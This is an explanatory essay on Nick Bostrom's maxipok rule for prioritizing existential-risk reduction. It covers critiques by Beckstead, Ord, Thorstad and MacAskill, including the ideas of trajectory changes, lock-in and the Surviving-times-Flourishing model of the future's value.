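# The maxipok rule: maximize the probability of an OK outcome, and its critics

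## What does the maxipok rule say, and when does it agree with expected value?

Maxipok is a rule of thumb in moral philosophy for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole. Such people have limited money and working time to divide among causes such as malaria nets, basic research, economic growth, pandemic defences and stronger political institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that they put their effort where it would most raise the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. Any future that avoids one counts as an "OK outcome", and "maxipok" is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome".

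The rule is most relevant to longtermists, who hold that what matters most about today's biggest decisions is their effect on the far future. According to *Against Maxipok* (2026), an online summary of a longer critique, many of them believe that improving the far future just means reducing existential risk. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe and partly on what else about the future we can change now.

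### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in a desirable way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity must die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, so only a premature extinction can be a loss that anyone might prevent. Greaves adds that nothing need have gone wrong if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, or gives way to beings with a comparable intelligence and capacity for well-being. The definition therefore refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "the human species".

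Bostrom sorts the catastrophes into four classes by their relation to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach it, for instance because civilization collapses and does not recover. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later permanently ruins them. This scheme replaced the one in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which divided the catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

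People can be alive, and numerous, in every class of existential catastrophe except extinction. Standard examples are a global dictatorship that never falls and a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level ever after. A future can therefore be free of extinction and still fail to be OK. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, as "endurable" global risks, because humanity could eventually recover from them. A future that includes such episodes can still count as OK in the rule's technical sense.

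Deciding which futures fall short takes a value judgement. Two people could agree on every fact about a future civilization and still disagree about whether it is dismally flawed, because they have different values. Bostrom also did not set a numerical threshold. His 2002 paper describes a future in which beings who spend resources on things we value, such as play, keep what they own but hold an ever smaller share of the total. He says this may or may not be an existential catastrophe, depending on how much potential is wasted.

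A totalitarian regime that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape is a borderline case under Bostrom's definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) therefore proposed, in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, that an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The regime counts as an existential catastrophe under this definition, because entering it destroys most of the expected value whether or not humanity later escapes. The definition doesn't specify how large the fraction must be. Greaves notes that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable readings, and regards the vagueness as a fair reflection of the concept.

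Leaving the line between an OK outcome and a catastrophe vague is probably fine in ordinary conversation, but it is more awkward in a rule for maximizing the probability of an OK outcome. Suppose a future would lose 70% of its potential value. If a catastrophe means losing at least 90%, this future is OK, and shifting probability to it from extinction counts as progress under maxipok. If a catastrophe means losing at least 50%, both outcomes are catastrophes, and the same shift counts for nothing. The expected value of the shift is the same under either definition.

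### The argument from the number of future lives

The case for giving existential risk such weight is mostly arithmetic, but it rests on a few moral assumptions. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that a life is not worth less because many others exist. He also assumes that a life of given length and quality is worth the same whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) needs weaker assumptions. Its conclusion holds even with some discounting for time, and it is enough that some significant part of what is good adds up in this way.

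The next step is to estimate how much would be lost in a catastrophe. A deliberately modest assumption is that humanity never leaves Earth, and that the planet supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If a project lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8), a reduction too small for anyone to detect, it saves 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or a hundred million, lives in expectation.

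Bostrom also does the calculation for a much larger future, in which minds running on computers spread through space and live the equivalent of 10^52 ordinary human lives. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 expected lives, and considers a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. The paper puts the benefit at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, but its own inputs give 10^30, so it understates the benefit by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error doesn't change the argument, since the conclusion depends so little on the exact exponents.

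The meaning of "reducing the risk" poses a more serious difficulty. Averting a catastrophe this century secures 10^16 lives only if humanity then survives for another billion years, or ten million centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) calculates that for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long at a constant level of risk, the risk per century must be about one or two in a million. The longtermist estimates he cites for the present century are mostly between 15% and 20%.

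If the risk in Bostrom's modest scenario is a constant 20% a century, getting through this century secures, in expectation, about five centuries' worth of lives, or 5 × 10^9. Lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 is then worth about 50 lives rather than a hundred million. Defenders reply that the danger may be concentrated in the near future and then fall to a permanently low level, a view known as the Time of Perils Hypothesis. If that is true, the value is close to the original figure. The case for astronomical stakes therefore depends heavily on this hypothesis, which is a claim about the next ten million centuries.

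### The wording of the rule and its limits

The 2013 version of the rule is to "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", and Bostrom defines an OK outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". The 2002 version differs only in using "okay" for "OK" and "disaster" for "catastrophe".

Bostrom's 2002 paper introduces maxipok as, at best, "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion". It is not absolutely valid, because there are other moral objectives besides preventing a global disaster. The rule is meant to help people set priorities when they act out of concern for humankind as a whole, not when a parent is deciding how to spend an evening or a debtor is deciding whether to repay a loan. Bostrom worried that altruistic effort gets diverted to projects that feel good, and that this problem is especially bad for existential risks because they are abstract and have not yet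 hurt anybody. Behind this worry was Bostrom's view that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

*Astronomical Waste* is much less guarded. It says that reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, and that the instruction to maximize expected utility can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!". The papers differ largely because they address different audiences. A utilitarian has only one ultimate aim and so should pursue the dominant way of serving it, whereas the 2002 and 2013 papers address people who may have several aims. It still matters which statement a critic is addressing, and one reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that a heuristic is not the kind of thing that can be false.

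Maxipok and maximin both sound like advice to guard against disaster, but maxipok takes into account how probable the disaster is, while maximin selects the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action removes existential risk entirely. Bostrom's example is a collapse of the physical vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. Because the worst case for every option therefore includes extinction, maximin can only compare how well each option turns out if extinction is imminent. Bostrom observes that under maximin, everyone should therefore start partying. He also calls maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that accepts whatever is good enough. That description fits in that all OK outcomes count equally, but maxipok still requires making the probability of an OK outcome as high as possible.

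### Reasons that do not rest on counting lives

Someone who rejects the arithmetic may still care about existential catastrophe. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom draws on the philosopher Robert Adams, who prefers to base ethics in this area on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. Extinction would be the failure of that project. Bostrom also suggests that the living may have a custodial duty to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors. These are good reasons to take the subject seriously, but they are weaker support for maxipok in particular, since a custodial duty does not by itself determine how to weigh a small change in risk against the relief of present poverty.

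The conclusion changes again on views that count only the interests of actual people. *Astronomical Waste* concedes that if nobody alive when it was written will see space settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. That loss would be terrible but in the same range as the losses from hunger and disease, so existential risk would be one very important concern among others. If some of those people might live to enjoy that future, speed also matters to them, because they need the technology to arrive before they die.

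Bostrom's remaining argument starts from moral uncertainty. Our present ideas about what is valuable may be confused, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best things a civilization could do. If so, keeping the choice open for wiser successors is very valuable. The value of being able to decide later with better information is called option value. An existential catastrophe destroys it by removing either the people who would have chosen or their power to change course.

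The argument has the advantage of not requiring a settled theory of value. But it does depend on later generations using the option, and Bostrom's version requires humanity to have both great powers and a propensity to use them wisely, neither of which survival alone guarantees. He also writes about improving our ability to recognize value, as well as preserving it, and such an improvement might make an OK future better without making it more probable.

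### When the rule and expected value agree

That possibility is easiest to examine in symbols. Let P be the probability of an OK outcome, K the expected value of the future if the outcome is OK, and C its expected value if there is a catastrophe. The expected value of the future as a whole is then

P × K + (1 − P) × C, which equals C + P × (K − C).

If K and C stay the same whatever anyone does, and K is greater than C, then every increase in P increases the expected value, so maxipok ranks the options exactly as expected value does. A large part of the rule's appeal is that, under these conditions, someone choosing between two projects of similar cost only needs to know which makes catastrophe less likely, not whether the future holds 10^16 lives or 10^52. Without these conditions, the two may still agree, for instance when the safest option also leads to the best future, but they don't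 have to.

It is not obvious that K exceeds C. Bostrom noted in 2002 that counting extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than extinction. Greaves lists positions that cast doubt on this assumption, including views that give strong priority to preventing suffering and the view that humanity harms other animals so much that its early end would be a gain. On any of these views, raising P could lower the total.

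C can also change, because it averages over outcomes ranging from a quick, painless extinction to a permanent tyranny in which most people are miserable. Shifting some probability from such a tyranny to painless extinction raises C and leaves P unchanged. That shift increases expected value but makes no difference under maxipok.

The main trouble, though, comes from K. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the person wastes the resources at hand. Setting the value of a catastrophe at zero, they split the benefit of the action into two parts:

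(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. They call the rest its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe does not happen. Maxipok counts only the existential impact, so it favors a policy that raises P from 80% to 81% but lowers K by 2%. If K starts at 100, that policy reduces expected value from 80 to 79.38. The policy would break even if K fell by about 1.2%.

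*Astronomical Waste* contains an argument that the speed of technological progress hardly changes K. Speed seems important to a utilitarian because Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forfeits at least 10^13 potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could cause or prevent last years or decades. If an OK future lasts a billion years, arriving ten years late loses one part in 10^8 of its value, while one percentage point of existential risk reduces expected value as much as a delay of ten million years. When the choice is between safety and speed, K is therefore nearly fixed, and maxipok gives the right answer by an enormous margin.

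However, a surviving civilization might do better or worse in ways other than speed. Its values, its institutions, or the share of its resources that goes to anything worthwhile could differ, and a lasting difference of even 1% in any of these would matter as much as ten million years of delay. In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. Later disputes about maxipok are mostly about whether K is fixed, and Beckstead was among the first to argue that it is not.

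## Can changes smaller than an existential catastrophe matter as much?

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, agrees with Bostrom that our effects on the far future matter most, but doubts that reducing existential risk must be the best way to improve it. Bostrom argues that the future could be enormously valuable, and that an existential risk of x% reduces its expected value by x%. But other changes could also raise or lower the value of the whole future by some percentage. If one generation taught the next slightly better moral values and the improvement lasted, everything afterwards might go slightly better, even if catastrophe became no less likely.

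### Three kinds of benefit

Beckstead distinguishes three kinds of benefit from doing good. Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, which are fairly predictable and come soon, mainly a better life for the child. It may also speed up development very slightly, because the child will be more productive as an adult and the parents will have more time for other things.

The remaining kind is a trajectory change. Beckstead uses "the world's trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future will unfold, which we can picture as graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Speeding up development moves the world along the same graphs faster, whereas a trajectory change alters their shape. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, and the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin would be a much smaller one.

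Trajectory changes are close to what social scientists call path dependence. People type on QWERTY keyboards because the layout happened to suit typewriters and many people learned it, and by now it would be hard to switch to a better one. Trajectory changes have to last much longer than that and be things that could easily have gone otherwise. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have, so he mostly sped up development. By contrast, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and its legal standing now makes it hard to amend.

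Beckstead accepts a general presumption that future people will fix whatever we get wrong, but he sees two exceptions. If values change, future people may not agree that something is a problem. A bad convention may also become so entrenched that replacing it isn't worth the effort.

### The disputed step in the argument for maxipok

Before publishing a short version of this objection, Beckstead sent it to Bostrom. It reconstructs Bostrom's argument in six steps:

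1. Humanity's future influence is, in expectation, astronomically large.
2. If so, the future has an astronomically large expected value.
3. If the future has that much expected value, the most important thing is to maximize humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions reduce existential risk, in expectation, by amounts that are not ridiculously small.
5. If what matters most is maximizing that potential, and some of our actions reduce existential risk by such amounts, then what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.
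6. Therefore, what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead doubts step 5. Bostrom had good arguments that existential risk matters more than proximate benefits or faster development, and Beckstead adds figures to support them. If humanity's expected future is 10 billion years long, lowering the risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. Making the present century go twice as well adds the equivalent of only 100 years, and we could probably speed up progress by a few decades at best. But these comparisons leave out the smaller trajectory changes.

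Working to make the future one millionth better could do more good than working to prevent extinction, even though extinction is the bigger problem. Suppose humanity has a 0.8 probability of surviving, and that the future is worth V if it does and nothing if it does not. Making every surviving future one millionth better adds 0.8 × V/1,000,000 to the expected value, the same as raising the probability of survival by 0.8 in a million. If a year's work could achieve that improvement, while a year's work on extinction would raise the probability of survival by only 0.1 in a million, the first would do eight times as much good. Where effort does the most good therefore depends on how tractable each problem is and how many people are already working on it, as well as on its size.

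Beckstead therefore replaces the last three steps:

- Step 4′: Some of our actions change our development trajectory, in expectation, by amounts that are not ridiculously small.
- Step 5′: If what matters most is maximizing humanity's potential, and some of our actions change our trajectory by such amounts, then what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions change our trajectory.
- Step 6′: Therefore, what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions change our trajectory.

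Beckstead calls the new conclusion, step 6′, strictly more plausible than step 6 but less focused. Preventing an existential catastrophe is itself a trajectory change, so anyone who accepts step 6 must also accept step 6′, but step 6′ could be true even if step 6 were false. However, step 6′ gives much less guidance.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom replied by e-mail that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it. If we keep weakening it, we eventually arrive at something like "do what is best", where a philosopher could rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". Bostrom wrote that to get something useful, we have to look at the world and not just at our concepts.

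Bostrom also thought the two principles were closer than they looked, because many trajectory changes, such as getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state, are already existential catastrophes. He accepted that we would need "a more complicated calculation" if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good. But he gave two reasons to expect a sharper division between good and bad futures: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible trajectory over time.

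Bostrom conceded that maxipok misses some effects. A fuller analysis would include the value of preventing futures that are worse than nothing, and the effects of global values and coordination getting somewhat better or worse. How much these things matter depends partly on unsettled questions about what is valuable. He therefore suggested aiming for a civilization that we could trust to settle such questions if possible, and otherwise to find widely acceptable compromises.

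Beckstead agreed that a lot depends on whether surviving civilizations converge on something near the best outcome. The more confident we are that they do, the more useful the concept of existential risk becomes. But unless we can be highly confident, he added, we cannot conclude from the size of the future alone that reducing existential risk comes first.

In the example above, a 90% chance that convergence will erase the small improvement cuts its value to a tenth. It is then worth as much as a 0.08-in-a-million increase in the probability of survival, slightly less than the 0.1 in a million that the same effort would achieve if spent on preventing extinction. If work on extinction were half as effective, the small improvement would again be worth more. So the argument needs further premises, as Beckstead says, and they have to come from facts about the world, as Bostrom says.

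### Broad and targeted strategies

Beckstead thinks that a focus on trajectory changes favors broad strategies, such as better education, science and political institutions, over targeted ones such as deflecting asteroids. We can list the main existential risks and study each of them, but there are too many possible small trajectory changes to do the same, and their importance often becomes clear only afterwards. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. When the US Constitution was framed, it was clear that the decision mattered, but it would have been hard to say which provisions would do the most good. Beckstead reasons that the worse we are at predicting something, the less our plans should depend on predicting it.

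An unpredictable effect is as likely to be bad as good, unless we have some reason to think that effects of its kind are good on average. Beckstead illustrates this problem with a rough calculation about speeding up development. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this causes extinction. If getting through the period in 99 years instead of 100 makes the war 1% less likely, it lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-8, which is worth 100 expected years of civilization, far more than the single year saved. But Beckstead admits that someone else might produce an equally reasonable calculation in which faster development loses 100 years.

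Beckstead therefore treats the choice between broad and targeted strategies as open. Targeted plans often have many speculative steps, while broad ones rely on assumptions about the distant effects of ordinary good works. Bostrom pointed out that maxipok doesn't favor either strategy, since the best way to reduce existential risk may be indirect, so someone who accepts maxipok could spend a career improving political institutions.

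### Comparing changes by the area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a mathematical way to compare these changes. He plots the value humanity realizes each year, from now until its end. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals the average value per year times the number of years. The value of an action is the area between the curves with and without it. The method assumes that value adds up over time, so it can't represent some moral theories, such as the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

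Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve, and compares them with reducing a near-term existential risk:

| Change | What happens | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything comes d years earlier | (final value − present value) × d |
| Speed-up | Progress is faster by a factor f | (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/f) × duration |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount g | g × duration |
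| Enhancement | Every year is better by a factor f | (f − 1) × average value × duration |
| Lower existential risk | The probability of survival rises by a factor f | (f − 1) × average value × duration |

"Value" in the last column means value per year. The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations, and they assume that an outside event, such as the sun burning out, sets the date of humanity's end. If humanity will instead die from a technology it invents, bringing all progress forward also brings the end forward. An advancement then loses d years at the present level of value.

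Advancing progress does not become more valuable just because the future is longer, which supports Bostrom's view that safety matters more than speed. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million, and Ord thinks improving the chance of survival by that much is much easier.

Enhancements, however, have the same formula as existential risk. Raising the probability of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 1.0125, so the increase is worth as much as making every year of a surviving future 1.25% better. Beckstead's example of slightly better moral values would be an enhancement if the improvement were permanent and proportional.

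However, a true enhancement must be something that would never have happened otherwise. If people would have made the same moral discovery a century later, making it now brings only a century of benefit. Ord notes that agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever began it first probably only made it happen sooner. Existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition, so preventing one passes this test much more easily. Ord considers this part of why reducing existential risk is so important.

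### Do smaller changes wash out?

Many people doubt that any smaller change could last long enough to matter. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* recently described this intuition that the effects of our actions tend to "wash out", often within years, and even more so over centuries and millennia. Suppose a reform makes the world 1% better, but the effect halves every thousand years. If humanity lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, the reform does as much good in total as a permanent improvement of about 1.4 parts in 100 million.

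*Past and future trajectory changes* surveys possible examples of historical changes that were extremely long-lasting, avoidable and morally significant. Its main example is the Indian caste system. Genetic evidence shows that marriage within castes goes back thousands of years, and some groups must have intermarried with their neighbors at a rate below 1%. It is harder to show that the system was avoidable. The survey's main evidence is that related invaders seem to have set up weaker class systems in ancient Persia, Greece and Rome, and that none of those places has anything comparable today. Even the most durable customs are weak evidence that anything we do now could last for most of the future, because 3,000 years is only about 1/330,000 of a billion years.

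Even if the effects of everything short of extinction fade over time, that wouldn't justify maxipok. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi point out that the effects of permanent dictatorships and other existential catastrophes with survivors would fade too. This would support a narrower rule, to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives. That rule would give no priority to preventing an AI takeover, even one that killed every human, because the AI would probably carry on a civilization of its own.

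MacAskill develops the point in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run must judge that the AI's civilization would be worse than ours. Someone who can make that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse to compare a century dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

Even extinction may be less exceptional than it looks, because another civilization could replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. That leaves about a 25% chance that it stays empty. Someone who thinks we can't tell which civilizations would be better should therefore value preventing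 extinction about 75% less than if nobody would replace us.

### How the future could become locked in

MacAskill's main answer to the wash-out objection is that the future may be less changeable than the past, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in one slot. Past rulers lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, made mistakes, or faced new technologies and foreign rivals. Advanced technology could remove each of these causes and lead to lock-in, in which the world enters a state, or a path towards one, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill and Assadi consider two mechanisms of lock-in most plausible.

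One is a set of institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, MacAskill describes how a dominant world power could set this up. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then make all military and police robots obey that constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places in case one was destroyed. As the working versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty in the same way, if each could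 verify what the other's machines would do.

An obvious objection is that an AGI that keeps learning will change its beliefs, and therefore its view of what the constitution requires. Its concepts might shift too. After ten thousand years of contact with new kinds of mind, it might apply the word "person" quite differently, and so act differently under the same written rule. Checking with the original copy of the AGI helps only up to a point, because the original would have to learn about the new cases before ruling on them, and that learning could cause the same drift. An AGI may also sometimes have good reason to act at random, and over a long enough period a chance action might let the world escape the constitution.

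These are serious objections to the idea of a society frozen forever, but MacAskill's argument requires only that the starting point keep making a predictable difference to how good the future is. A liberal constitution and a fascist one might both change beyond recognition over a million years and still lead to very different futures. The choice between them would be irrelevant only if drift eventually brought both to the same range of outcomes, and nobody knows whether it would.

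The other mechanism is the division of space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart, a target light-years away is hard to hit, and defenders can put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. If so, whoever gets a star system first could keep it indefinitely. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would hold most of the universe's resources from then on, while an auction would favor the richest. Settlement may begin soon after AGI exists. According to MacAskill, a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

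Castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage, until someone invented a way past them. MacAskill replies that a civilization that has already discovered everything it can will not face any new weapons. But it doesn't follow that defense will have the upper hand at that point. Secure borders would also protect only the owners' territory, not their values. For their values to last, the owners would have to live indefinitely, design successors who agree with them, or fix their own beliefs. MacAskill thinks future technology may allow all three.

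Lock-in could effectively begin before any of this technology exists. A government that can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The framers of the US Constitution may have achieved it by accident, if the United States builds the first superintelligent AI and then uses AGI to enforce institutions based on their ideas.

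MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Both estimates are personal judgements and depend heavily on AGI arriving soon. But small changes can matter even if lock-in is uncertain. A 1% improvement with a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent is worth as much in expectation as a certain, permanent improvement of 0.1%, and vastly more than the fading reform described above.

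If lock-in comes through a few recognizable events, such as the writing of an AGI's constitution or the first treaty on settling space, Beckstead's case for broad strategies is weaker, because people could target those events directly. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes such measures, including a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space and clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless governments renewed them.

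## Is there more to gain from a better future than from a safer one?

If changes made this century can last, it matters how far a future in which humanity survives would fall short of the best one possible. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, that it would probably fall very far short. A world that escaped every catastrophe might still achieve less than a tenth of what it could. In that case, making the future better might do more good than making it safer.

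### Surviving and Flourishing

The argument uses a model that MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set out in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), in which the expected value of the future is roughly Surviving (S) × Flourishing (F). S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which is exceptionally good but not perfect.

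This is the earlier formula P × K + (1 − P) × C, with C set to zero and K measured against the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell leave out everything before 2100, on the longtermist view that nearly all the value comes later, and assume that nobody can now change the probability of surviving in later centuries. A world run by an AI with the wrong goals would probably have some value, good or bad. To justify setting C to zero, they therefore count a future as a failure to survive if, by 2100, something has practically guaranteed that its value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

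In MacAskill's main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising F to 100% with the risk unchanged would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would be as good as removing all the risk, since 0.8 × 12.5% is also 10%.

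In general, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F). It is very sensitive to the inputs:

| S | F | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from perfecting Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

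The ratio is the same if we compare closing 1% of each gap instead of the whole gap. But if we compare raising S or F by one percentage point, the ratio is S/F, which is 8 in the main example and 99 in the last row. The figure of 9,801 is so large partly because 1% of a 1% risk is only a hundredth of a percentage point. Forethought prefers the proportional comparison. Neither comparison measures how much work either improvement would take.

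S and F are also personal judgements, which can change a lot. On the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists), Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI and philosophy, quoted a passage from the series about how MacAskill's estimate of F changed. MacAskill put F below 1% in his book *What We Owe the Future*, later raised it to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. With S at 80%, raising F from 1% to 5% lowers the ratio from 396 to 76.

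The advantage disappears when S falls to the level of F. If F is 10%, the risk of catastrophe would have to reach 90%, which is higher than most pessimists estimate. With the same F, someone who thinks we have only a 30% chance of surviving AI would still get a ratio of nearly 4. But some people who are that worried also think an AI that reliably did what its makers intended would bring about most of the good we could hope for. If S is 30% and F is 90%, removing the risk is worth 21 times as much as perfecting Flourishing. The case depends much more on F being low than on S being high.

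### Why F might be so low

A surviving civilization could do very well either because many kinds of future are nearly as good as the best one, or because people work out what is best and pursue it. *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues against the first possibility. It treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so one serious moral mistake can eliminate most of that value.

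Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A civilization that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but the product is less than 0.07. A civilization could also do badly without scoring very low on any one factor, since ten factors at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11.

Mistakes that would matter this much are easy to imagine. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests that a civilization might depend on the suffering of digital minds, or might devote itself to satisfying preferences when something else makes a life go well. It might also leave half the resources of space unused, which could lose as much value as a one-in-two chance of extinction. The blogger, who works for Forethought, adds that no past society came close to the best it could have been. Many kept slaves, and ours keeps animals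 in factory farms on an enormous scale.

The conclusion relies heavily on multiplying the factors, so it depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose a civilization has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0.1 on each of five factors. If the scores are independent, the expected product is about 5%. If the civilization's wisdom or foolishness determines all five, so that they are all 1 or all 0.1, it is about 50%. Real moral mistakes are probably somewhere in between. A society that thinks carefully about animals may be more likely to think carefully about digital minds, but many people have recognized one injustice and missed another.

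A low score also doesn't mean that life would be bad. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, Moorhouse worried about a "missing mood" in the way the series measures value. A future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could be far better than the present, and its joy and freedom would be real, even if that fraction makes it sound barren.

### Would survivors find and pursue what is good?

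A small target is easier to hit if people know where it is and want to hit it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that future people will meet these conditions. Most of society would aim at a near-best future only if people came to share the correct moral view and cared enough to act on it.

Today's moral agreement is weak evidence that people's values will converge. People who need each other's cooperation can agree to forbid theft and murder and still disagree about how to use a galaxy. Advanced AI might help them reflect, but some won't want to, and others may start from different values and disagree even more after reflecting. If there are no objective moral facts, it isn't clear why everyone who reflects should reach the same conclusions. If there are, they might be so strange or demanding that people who learned them would not want to comply.

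Great wealth might make this less of a problem. Someone who owned a galaxy could satisfy every ordinary want with a tiny part of it, so even a weak moral motive might determine how they used the rest. But some selfish wants have no obvious limit, such as wanting to live longer, to make more copies of oneself, or to own more than a rival. Moral aims can also be mistaken. A devout owner might fill the galaxy with temples because they sincerely believed it was their duty. If the rich devoted 90% of their resources to moral aims, but only a twentieth of that went to good ones, just 4.5% of their resources would be well used.

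The outcome is riskiest if one person controls everything. Suppose that 5% of people would find the right view and act on it, and that a dictator is as likely as anyone else to do so. Then the future has a 5% chance of being excellent and a 95% chance of missing most of its value. If everyone instead has an equal share of the universe and uses it separately, about 5% of the resources are certain to go to the best use. The expected value is the same, but people can also trade.

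Trade could help a lot if people want different things. Suppose the 5% want to fill distant galaxies with flourishing lives, while everyone else mostly cares about what happens near Earth. The 5% could give up their share of the solar system in exchange for the distant galaxies, and nearly all of the universe would go to the best use. But if other groups want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, the 5% have little to offer and may end up with not much more than their original share.

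Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Someone might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless others met their demands, and such threats could destroy much of the value that trade produced. So F could be well above 10% if power stays widely spread and people can enforce agreements, but close to zero, or even negative, if they can't.

### Can anyone do much about it?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns tractability, or how much progress a given effort would make. He therefore claims only that work on Flourishing is comparable in priority to work on Surviving.

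Forethought gives several reasons for pessimism. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for owning other star systems would probably need international agreement. People may actively oppose some improvements, such as rights for AIs, because they would lose out. Some of the problems will arise only after AI has become very powerful. By then AI can do far more of the work, and today's efforts may be irrelevant. If AI becomes that powerful within a few years, a new field might not have time to produce anything useful.

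The main reply is that AI safety once looked just as hopeless. MacAskill and Trammell were sceptical of it when there were hardly any places to work or donate, but years of research and new organizations proved them wrong. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and we hear less about speculative fields that never became tractable.

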